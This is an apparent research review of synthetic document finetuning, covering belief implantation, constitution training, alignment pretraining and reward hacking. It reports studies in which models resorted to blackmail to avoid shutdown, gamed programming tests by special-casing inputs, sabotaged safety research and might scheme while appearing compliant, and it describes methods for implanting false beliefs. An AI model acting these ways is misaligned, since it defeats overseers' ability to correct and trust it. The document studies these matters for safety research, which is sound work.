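Højmark and Scheurer left the tag out so that their models would act on the claims. They found that recall increased most when they put the actual prompts from their tests in front of the training documents. With some models, however, this made the answers read like web documents and damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, so they largely stopped doing it. They also found that synthetic documents can contain accidental labels. The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in their data, and a model could learn to associate a theory with a recurring fictional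 expert. To limit such repetition, they gave the document writer random names to use and a list of names and phrases to avoid.

### Fringe physics in the prompt

A developer can also supply the theory in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The main difficulty is then often that the model accepts the prompt's claims too readily. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of the eight models tested.

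Models also make poor use of information about how reliable a source is. Suppose a source picks the right one of four answers with probability r and spreads its mistakes evenly. If it picks D, the odds of D against any other answer should change by a factor of

3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, the source is only guessing, so the factor is 1 and the odds should not change. At r = 0, the source is always wrong, so a reader should rule D out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that Gemma and Qwen models moved substantially towards the suggested answer in both cases. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their answers more for popular sources than for reliable ones, though telling them to assess reliability first helped. Bigger and newer models were better at recognising true claims but not at weighing sources.

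Telling a model to ignore a source doesn't always work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised two sources with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. That source still influenced an average of 32% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 9% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, gave models the opposite instruction. They set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, based on GPT-5.1, and uploaded ten papers to each from viXra, an online archive for work outside the scientific mainstream. One set covered gravitational waves, and the other covered the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains. They told the models to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream science, and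 not to give references that would lead back to viXra.

The two physicists on the team wrote 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On gravitational waves, standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the custom version 1.4 (averages calculated from the individual marks). On four of the five questions about the fine-structure constant, both physicists gave the custom version 0 or 1. The answers were fluent, and the non-physicists on the team could not have found the errors without help.

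The gravitational-wave answers show that a model's output can keep the observations while replacing the theory. The custom version's answers described the signals recorded by the LIGO detectors as real but attributed them to waves in field intensity or in the vacuum rather than to distortions of spacetime. Similarly, an eighteenth-century chemist agreed with Lavoisier that metals gain weight when they burn but disagreed with him about the cause.

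The papers on the fine-structure constant presented rival theories, deriving it variously from the packing of spheres, the golden ratio, chaos theory and electrons shaped like knots. The model's output described its formulas for the constant as "mutually consistent" and presented the different derivations as a shared view that the constant follows from deeper laws. But the knot theory predicts that one divided by the constant is about 136.85, whereas the measured value is about 137.036. The output included the predicted value without mentioning the disagreement.

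Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration, and it did not test whether the models believed the papers. The instructions forbade comparison with mainstream science, so a model that did not believe the papers would have answered the same way. The team did not report a version with the papers but without those instructions, which would have shown how persuasive the papers were by themselves. They also did not challenge the models' answers. When Slocum and colleagues challenged models that had been given false claims in a prompt, the models often dropped those claims. The physicists also chose the papers, wrote the questions and marked the answers, although errors this large leave little room for bias.

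### Training a model to believe what a tag states

Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt, as deeply as if SDF had instilled that claim. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

Researchers had a language model write about 10,000 false facts on subjects from physics to pop music, such as that light travels slower than sound in air. For each fact they used, they generated documents written as if it were true. Each training example consisted of a tag containing the fact, followed by one of the documents. They trained the model to predict only the document, hoping it would learn a general habit of treating the tag's contents as true.

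Training on documents alone did not confine the false beliefs to prompts with the tag. In one version, false beliefs leaked at a rate of 0.56 when the prompt had no tag, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF models. The researchers therefore added everyday questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. They also put true facts in the tag so that the model would not learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood. At higher learning rates, the model began to believe the facts even without the tag.

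They then tested Qwen3-8B on facts it had never seen in training. On simple questions, belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 0.86 after 10,000. In a separate comparison that counted only answers with no mention of the tag, belief was lower, at about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. With false claims from two public datasets, the same measure rose from about 0.16 to 0.6.

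The trained model held to the claims much more firmly than an ordinary prompted model, but less firmly than one trained by SDF on the particular fact. In one test, a user objected twice, first saying that reliable sources disagreed and then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model kept affirming the claim in the tag in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model did so in 47%. The trained model did worse on claims that contradicted basic knowledge, as SDF-trained models did, and on claims about events after its original training data ended.

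The Jacobian lens showed almost no sign of disbelief in the trained model. At the end of the tag on false claims, the average count of prominent words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the activations was 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained model, about the same as for true claims. But the lens reading did not predict which claims the model would defend, so the absence of these words is not evidence of a firm belief. The training also lowered the count for false statements in the prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the effect was not limited to tagged claims.

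Some answers still referred to the tag, with phrases such as "the provided facts". The researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without naming its source in the answer or the reasoning. This raised the share of claims that survived both objections to 55%. They acknowledge that this training may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without making it believe the claims more deeply.

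Before reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the claims, but it acted without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It was mostly following the information in the tag and could tell where that information came from. If stronger models are generally better at this, it may become harder to get them to mistake a supplied theory for their own knowledge.

Nearly all of the tests put a single sentence in the tag, which is much less than a theory. For the longest tags, the researchers rewrote each fact as a news article or a policy document. With these formats, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief without citation fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 before reinforcement learning, but after reinforcement learning it was at least 0.69 in every format. A page of phlogiston chemistry would be a harder test, because the model would have to use several connected claims at once and keep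 using them after the user had described Lavoisier's experiments.

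## Documents written to teach a model values

AI companies also use synthetic documents to shape how their models behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on documents about *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues call the text crucial to Claude's training.

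A constitution resembles a scientific framework more than most implanted claims do. Its principles are connected and come with reasons, and a model should be able to apply them to situations that no document describes, much as a phlogiston chemist could explain why a mouse suffocates in a sealed jar. But a constitution describes how the model should act rather than how the world works, so most of the experiments measure behavior more than belief.

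### Knowing about a character and acting like it

Developers usually teach good behaviour with example conversations and by rewarding good answers, but these methods can't cover every situation a model will meet. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace a failure of the Claude 4 models to such a gap. In one fictional test, the models read emails showing that they would be shut down and that the person responsible was having an affair, and they sometimes resorted to blackmail. Their safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, but in the test they could act on their own with software tools. The researchers think the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them to expect of an AI, partly through science fiction.

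Documents about a better-behaved AI might change that expectation, but the model would have to learn more than it did in the gravity experiment. It would have to learn what Claude is like, see that the description applies to itself, and act on it when misbehaving would be useful. Kutasov and colleagues found that their trained models gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, still showed this gap.

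Developers may use documents to teach a model facts about its intended character, to give it reasons for that character, or to change its behaviour. A quiz can test whether the model has learned the facts. Testing whether it has learned the reasons requires cases that the documents do not cover, and testing its behaviour requires situations that give it an incentive to misbehave.

A model can learn which values it is meant to have well before it acts on them. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on invented emails, blog posts and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits. When asked to list important values, the first models named more of the intended traits than before, but they did not reliably show those traits in conversation. The team needed many weeks to produce documents that improved results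 on most of their behavioural tests.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether writing about AI affects a model from the start of its training. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most of that text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and either behaves well, for one model, or misbehaves, for the other. The documents included news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and they explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

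The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was tempting but wrong, such as deceiving the model's developers to preserve its goals. The researchers had built the synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Text about AI in training | Wrong action, questions with matching documents | Wrong action, textbook questions |
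|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI, and it also helped on the textbook questions. The researchers then gave all the models the same assistant training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on good examples chose the wrong action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the training before assistant training gave most of the benefit.

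These effects are large for 1% of the text. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions based on material about AI safety, so even the textbook questions resemble the documents. Picking the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same documents in harder tests. Korbak and colleagues trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second copy on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, without any safety training.

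On the two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In conversation-based tests, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same as each other and at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. When the models had to carry out tasks, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

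If stories about bad AI help as much as stories about good AI, the model is probably not just imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. The researchers also note that they used only one kind of document and that about 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Giving a model reasons

Anthropic's experiments compared training on examples of good behaviour with training on examples that also explained it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in their tests. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still resisted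 each temptation, but usually explained why. With the best version of the instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, roughly matching the effect of 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. This is a good example of generalization, since none of the training conversations involved an AI facing shutdown. The low rate depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and misbehaviour was 19% without that step.

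Rewriting could have improved the answers in other ways besides adding reasons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a reason in a much simpler setting. They trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. Trained on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer also contained the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", it boxed 94.5%. When a neutral sentence about the question being part of a larger set replaced that one, it still boxed 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. Much of the apparent benefit of a reason may therefore come from something other than its content. The sentence about boxing also only stated the rule, so the experiment is a weak comparison for training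 on ethical arguments.

Anthropic also taught the constitution through documents. Kutasov and colleagues wrote some in different styles, including "Anthropic wants Claude to be like X" and "Empirically, Claude tends to be like X", and converted each set into conversations for comparison. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. On open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour, the documents had only a slight advantage.

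Training on a large collection of constitutional documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AI characters, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. They gave the characters' reasons and feelings as well as their actions. Anthropic does not know whether including the reasons and feelings was necessary or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

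Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalised it. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have separately improved recall and reduced blackmail.

### How much survives later training

After training on the documents, a model still needs assistant training and usually reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI found that the effects of its documents tended to disappear. This may be partly because the later training rewarded different things. Anthropic's runs used tasks designed to make the model harmless, which reinforced the documents' effects, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems. The two companies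 also used different documents and models, so the difference in results can't be confidently attributed to the rewards.

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They trained a model on documents about its specification before finetuning it on examples, to influence what it would conclude from those examples. As *Shallow Beliefs* describes, they used documents that linked two unrelated traits, such as certain cheese preferences and pro-American values. Training the model on one trait could then bring out the other. This resembles what happened with the old bird names, except that the researchers created the association themselves.

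In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy used a philosophy of impermanence as the specification, intended to make a model less attached to its own survival. They then continued training the finished models on unrelated questions, with answers written by the original model, and measured how often the models misbehaved in two fictional scenarios. At the worst point, a model trained only on examples had lost 88% of its improvement, and one trained on the documents first had lost 39%. The documents seem to have made the behaviour more durable, though each figure comes from a single run.

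Harmless training on other subjects can therefore wear away a value, and training that favours a different value can remove it much faster. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. A charter sets out which crews qualify and gives priority to those that have had the least work, without mentioning cost. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about this charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

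When the two criteria later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the finetuning with 164 of the decisions, or 2%, changed so that the job went to the cheapest crew even though it was the wrong choice under the charter. After this finetuning, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

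The value was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of decisions fitted both motives, so they gave the model no reason to prefer either, and every example that distinguished them favoured cost. In Bayesian terms, as with the bird names, the documents had influenced only the prior, which 164 examples against the charter can easily outweigh. Still, a developer checking for trouble might overlook 164 bad examples, and asking the model about its values would not reveal the change.

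The charter also allows the kind of test that a scientific framework needs, because researchers can leave some of its consequences out of the finetuning. The researchers described all seven clauses in the documents but finetuned the model on decisions that needed only five. GLM-4.5-Air then applied the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when they removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. Much of what looks like reasoning from principles may therefore come from examples in the documents.

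In a similar test with an invented programming language, finetuning on some of the rules made models less likely to follow the rest. Baines and colleagues also trained another model with reinforcement learning instead of finetuning. Sometimes this model chose the cheapest crew even after quoting the charter word for word in its written reasoning.

Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) tested whether documents add anything to good examples. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, they wanted to prevent the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training a model to comply with any request. They found that SDF worked no better than conversations based on a constitution, and that models trained with both showed more misbehaviour of a kind that appears only under certain conditions. They used documents for a narrower purpose than Anthropic did, so their result does not contradict the lower blackmail rate,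 but it is a reason not to assume that documents always help.

### Political outlooks

Political opinions also fall between facts and values. People's views on taxes, crime and the environment tend to go together even though none follows strictly from the others. A model could learn these associations in pretraining and then adopt a whole outlook from text about one subject.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, compares two ways of changing a model's outlook. In one, the researchers finetuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative beliefs. They then asked the models political questions and broader questions about their worldview, and tested them for gender bias in a practical task. The shift in outlook weakened as the tests moved further from the training conversations, but it still affected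 the practical task.

In the other, they used SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers on those topics but did not affect practical tasks or loosely related questions. The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. The two experiments differed in subject as well as format, so the subjects might explain part of the contrast. The conclusion does fit Google DeepMind's experience with models that could state the traits before they showed them.

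Finetuning on text about one subject can shift a model's politics on others, even if the text has no overt politics outside its subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that leaned right or left. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. The models also shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even food. When asked for its views on various social groups, the right-leaning model included extreme material in 28% of its answers, while the original model included none.

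Most of that change is leakage, because the economics of taxation does not bear on the worth of a social group. Examples in a prompt moved the original model in the same directions, but less. Preferences about trivial matters, such as jigsaw puzzles, hardly changed, so the training had not simply made the answers erratic. Even a balanced version of the economics answers moved the model somewhat to the right.

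The direction of the change is sometimes harder to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model trained to prefer coastal teams to become more liberal and one trained to prefer Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but usually in similar ways. A developer writing about thrift or loyalty might therefore change a model's politics unintentionally, and might wrongly predict the direction of the change.

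### Whether the documents could backfire

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that documents about good AI might eventually make a model distrust its developers. The argument has four steps:

1. The documents are fabricated, and nothing else in the training text refers to the events in them.
2. A capable model can recognise this and will store what they say differently from what it learns from real documents.
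3. When the model later reasons about how it was made, it will notice that its developers tried to manipulate its picture of the world.
4. The character that best fits this discovery is a familiar one from fiction, the sheltered child who learns that its parents lied and rebels against them.

A model that identified with this character might scheme against its developers while appearing well-behaved. The author calls the argument speculative.

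There is decent evidence that synthetic documents are recognisable. Google DeepMind found that its documents kept repeating a plot in which someone criticises Gemini and then has a sudden change of heart. On whether a model would treat such documents differently, the author cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model learned to rely more on definitions with a reliable tag. A critic replied that Slocum and colleagues found that the source named in a document made little difference. But a model that ignores the named source might still detect that a machine wrote the text. In Slocum and colleagues' probing experiment, training on synthetic documents left traces even when their content was true. The author adds that Slocum and colleagues used roughly 20 million training tokens per claim, while alignment pretraining can involve 11 billion.

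The claim that a model would resent the documents is much weaker than the claim that it would recognise them. Another critic argued that, to resent them, a model would have to understand its situation while it was still reading them, or recall them in detail long afterwards. By then it would have read synthetic text written for many other purposes and would have no obvious reason to single these documents out. Nor is it clear why a model would expect its training text to be natural, since developers always select it. The author answered that synthetic mathematics exercises only build a skill, whereas invented news about AI interferes with what the model believes about the world.

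Even if a model did feel manipulated, it might not rebel. A critic thought a model without a good starting character would be more likely to resent later training. The author agreed that the evidence is weak but worried that a distrustful character formed in pretraining would be hard to remove. No experiment has tested this part of the argument. Anthropic reports better behaviour in every model it has trained this way since Claude Opus 4.5, but a model that hid its distrust well could pass the same tests.

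Both sides supported telling the model what the documents are for. This may not make the documents much less effective, because Anthropic's stories were clearly fictional and still improved behaviour. But warnings had little effect in the experiments on false claims, so a label might not be enough to keep the model from learning the events as fact. A developer may have to explain the practice in separate documents, or use real writing that shows cooperation between people and AI, if enough of it exists.

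### Training a model on known falsehoods

The objections are stronger when the developer wants the model to believe something false. One safety proposal is to train a model on virology textbooks with deliberate errors, so that anyone trying to use it to build a biological weapon would be more likely to fail.

When Wang and colleagues published their SDF experiments, one critic called this kind of training a bad idea in general. The critic argued that pretraining text already contains lies and propaganda, but finetuning is one of the few ways a developer can give a model trusted information. Using it to deceive the model would damage trust that people may later want to rely on when making agreements with AI systems. The critic also thought lying is wrong apart from its consequences, and that the false beliefs might be shallow, like those of Soviet party members who could repeat what they had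 read in *Pravda* without really believing it.

Samuel Marks, one of Wang's co-authors, agreed that the technique could make widely used models distrustful, and recommended caution in using it outside research. But he thought that telling the model about the technique would remove most of the risk, even if developers did not reveal which beliefs were false. He compared this to a virology professor who announces on the first day that the course will contain some false information, to hinder anyone planning to misuse what they learn. Most students would probably accept this and keep trusting the professor about other things.

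The critic replied that the announcement might have the opposite effect on a model. If developers admit to lying in the most trusted part of training, the model may come to doubt everything they tell it. Marks's analogy works best when the disclosure has clear limits, such as a statement that only certain topics in virology are affected. Students can also use other courses to check what they are taught, whereas a model has few independent ways to check whether its developer is being honest about the extent of the falsehoods.

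Marks distinguished research models from models the public uses. Research models have fewer copies, and researchers already tell them false things in tests, such as that a user plans to rob a bank. Trust matters more with a model that acts in the real world. He was unsure how well this distinction would hold, because a deployed model might suspect that it is being tested and be just as distrustful.

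Models do seem able to keep a false belief despite disclosure. Marks reported that models told about the technique could not say which of their beliefs were synthetic, and Slocum and colleagues later found that such warnings only slightly reduced belief in many claims. Another researcher in the discussion proposed a harder test, which would implant 100 false facts, train the model to identify 50 of them, and see whether it could then identify the rest. The models of the time would probably not have kept their false beliefs under this test.

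However, disclosure to the model does not help its users. A medical student who asks an honest question about a virus would receive the same false answer as a would-be attacker. The developer would also have to warn users, or restrict the false answers to suspicious requests, which ordinary SDF does not do.

Objections based on honesty apply much less to a constitution. "Anthropic wants Claude to be honest" is true, and a developer can sincerely hold the principles behind it. "Claude tends to be honest" is harder to classify, because it may be false when the developer writes it and become true through training. A clearly labelled story doesn't present its events as real, but an invented news report about an honest AI does, even if the values it expresses are sincere.

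Documents about a rejected theory can either inform a model or deceive it. Priestley believed what he wrote about phlogiston, so a developer who trains a model on his treatises and identifies them as eighteenth-century chemistry gives it an accurate record of what a chemist thought. But a developer who commissions modern textbooks that teach phlogiston as fact deceives the model, even if every claim in them comes from Priestley.

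## Why a belief that reward hacking is acceptable did not shape later learning

If later training is likely to teach a model a bad habit, a developer might also use documents to teach it a harmless interpretation of that habit first. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny tried this on a model that was about to learn to cheat on programming tests, using documents that presented this kind of cheating as good behaviour for an AI. The model then spoke well of cheating, but learning to cheat led it to misbehave in other ways, and more so than a model that had never seen the documents.

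The documents supported the implanted view with reasons and an invented history, so it is more like a framework than a single false fact would be. But it is mainly a judgement about one kind of behaviour, and it explains far less than phlogiston theory did.

### Reward hacking and inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task. If the reward for a programming problem depends on passing tests, the model can write code that checks for the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or that exits with a success signal before any test runs.

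Training on a narrow bad habit such as reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Anthropic researchers later found, according to Jose and Stastny, that models that had learned to hack programming tasks also sabotaged safety research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that reward hacking on real coding problems led to deceptive behaviour.

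Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from carrying a habit over from training into later use. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, finetuned a model on hacked solutions with prompts that asked for code that passed only the visible test. Once that request was removed, the model hacked less than one trained without it.

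The Bayesian account of the old bird names suggests why this could work. Each hack that training rewards is evidence about what kind of assistant the model is:

odds of bad character after a hack = odds before × P(hack | bad) / P(hack | good)

Suppose a badly behaved assistant would hack half the time and a well-behaved one 5% of the time. Each hack then multiplies the odds that the assistant is badly behaved by ten. If the prompt asks for hacks, a well-behaved assistant would also hack about half the time, so a hack no longer changes those odds. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation: the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general.

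Jose and Stastny's documents were meant to teach the model that reward hacking is compatible with good character in every context, without an instruction in the prompt. This approach would be useful if a developer could not control the later training, or if the reasons for accepting a behaviour were too long to fit in a prompt.

### The two stages of training

The universe context described a world in which AI researchers had come to value reward hacking because it exposes faults in tests. Language models used this context to write about 56,000 documents, totaling about 200 million tokens. That is roughly ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each of their claims. One document is a magazine article dated 2035 that looks back on an invented school of thought called the "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm". Jose and Stastny added an equal amount of web text and finetuned Llama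 3.3 70B on the mix with LoRA.

The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so honest solutions would generally fail. The prompt described the two hacks. For each problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers ran this five times for each condition without the documents and four times for each with them. As a control, they used a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

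The researchers gave the model belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They also asked it to judge hacked solutions, presented either as its own work or as another AI's.

The overall misalignment score is the average of ten results, from 0 to 1. For eight of them, a second language model improvised 101 difficult scenarios and scored the tested model's responses for eight kinds of bad behaviour. The other two results come from fictional office scenarios. In one, the tested model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

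### The belief and the behaviour came apart

On every belief test, the model trained on the documents expressed the new view significantly more often than the original model. The tests included debates with another model and a side-by-side comparison with a true account, the test that inverse-cube gravity had failed.

After learning to hack, the models trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those trained without them. Only one of the 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine picks the four highest scores, so the probability of this result by chance is 1/126, or 0.008. The models trained on the documents also scored worse on all ten components, though some of these overlap heavily, such as "concerning" and "needs attention".

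Inoculation prompts kept the original model's scores close to those of models that never learned to hack. One prompt said the only goal was to make the grading script pass. The other said hacking would help test the environment and counted as aligned behaviour, which is nearly what the documents said. The prompts also worked on the model trained on the documents, although the first was unreliable.

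Approval of hacking did not predict protection from its effects. On average, the model trained on the documents rated hacked solutions more favourably than the original model did given the first inoculation prompt. Yet that prompt protected the original model, while the documents left the trained model worse off.

Inoculation prompting also has limits. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out bad behaviour in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Inoculation may therefore confine the misbehaviour to certain prompts instead of removing it. The problem was smaller, but did not disappear, when models learned from their own outputs, as they do in reinforcement learning. Jose and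 Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny's explanation is that documents can create a new association but cannot easily override an old one. Llama presumably learned in pretraining that AI systems that cheat tend to be bad in other ways. The documents had to break that link to protect Llama.

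They tested the first half of this idea with about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. One document was a museum label about an invented study of 137 AI models, in which the models that hacked most also reasoned most like consequentialists. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack alone substantially raised the share of consequentialist reasoning in Llama's answers to moral questions, but the two together did. The documents had therefore changed what the model learned from the same programming problems.

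This makes it unlikely that the main experiment failed because its documents were too few or had no effect on later training. The successful set was only about a third as large. The invented sources are also less likely to have been the problem, since both sets relied on them.

But the two experiments differ in more than the age of the association. The documents had to produce a trait in one experiment and prevent one in the other. Consequentialist answers may also be easier to change than behaviour across a hundred difficult scenarios. As Jose and Stastny point out, the main documents were also meant to add a new association between hacking and helpfulness.

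A further experiment could separate these possibilities by first teaching a model the link between hacking and consequentialism, then training it on documents that deny the link, and only then teaching it to hack. If the model still became more consequentialist, documents would seem to be poor at removing even recently learned associations. If it did not, the strength of what Llama learned in pretraining would be a better explanation.

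O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to get the benefits of inoculation without overriding what the model had already learned. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a model with 120 billion weights. Their documents said that AI systems may behave badly for research purposes when this token is in the prompt, but behave well otherwise. The token had no earlier meaning, and the model could still regard harmful behaviour as harmful.

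They then finetuned the model on reckless medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the prompt. Without the token at test time, the model had an average broad misalignment rate of 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. It also gave less reckless advice, although ordinary inoculation prompting reduced such advice further.

This fits Jose and Stastny's explanation, but the experiments differ in many ways. O'Brien and colleagues trained all of the model's weights on 300 million tokens of documents before assistant training. Their model also had a cue in its prompt during the harmful training, while Jose and Stastny's documents were meant to make such a cue unnecessary.

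Much of the protection may come from the cue, which gives the model a context to attach the bad behaviour to. O'Brien and colleagues made other versions of the documents in which the token meant something harmless, such as relating every question to baking. These lowered broad misalignment by 13 percentage points on average, about two-thirds of the 20-point reduction from the documents about unsafe behaviour. An inoculation prompt also provides such a context, but a general belief that hacking is acceptable does not. An unfamiliar phrase in the prompt isn't enough by itself, since the model that wasn't trained on the documents had one and was not protected.

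### Why the documents made things worse

If the documents failed to override the old association, that would explain why they gave no protection, but not why they increased the harm. The documents may have already made the model worse before it learned to hack. On the blackmail scenario, its rate of misaligned responses rose from about 0 to about 0.9 after training on the documents alone. Support for blackmail does not follow from the claim that hacking exposes faulty tests, so this looks like leakage. Jose and Stastny are unsure of the cause and note that critics find the scenario unrealistic.

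They therefore recalculated the scores without it.

| Model and training | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, learned to hack | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Documents, learned to hack | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |
| Documents, loopholes closed | 0.298 | 0.334 | +0.036 |

The gap between the two hacking models was 0.033 before reinforcement learning and 0.134 after, so about three-quarters of the final gap appeared during training. It remained statistically significant (p = 0.016). The model with documents changed much less when the loopholes were closed, so the larger rise depended on learning to hack. The original model's rise was small on this measure, so there was little emergent misalignment for inoculation prompting to prevent.

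The researchers also checked whether the synthetic documents were too concentrated by adding more web text until the synthetic ones made up 10% or 1% of the training documents. Misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly instead of falling, even though the 1% mixture contained only about 1,500 synthetic documents. The researchers did not report teaching these models to hack, so a diluted set might still have given better protection later.

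Faster hacking is another possible cause. Nearly every run with the documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, so those models might have had more practice. Jose and Stastny give a good reason to doubt this. The training compares each solution with the average for its group, so once every solution in a group hacks successfully, none scores above average and the model almost stops changing. The models that hacked reached a hacking rate of about 100% with or without the documents, and misalignment in the models with documents did not keep rising after that point.

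The speed of learning also counts against the idea that inoculation works only by making a behaviour less surprising. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection. The documents seem to have made hacking easier to learn, but they gave no protection. The meaning or context that the model associates with the behaviour must matter too.

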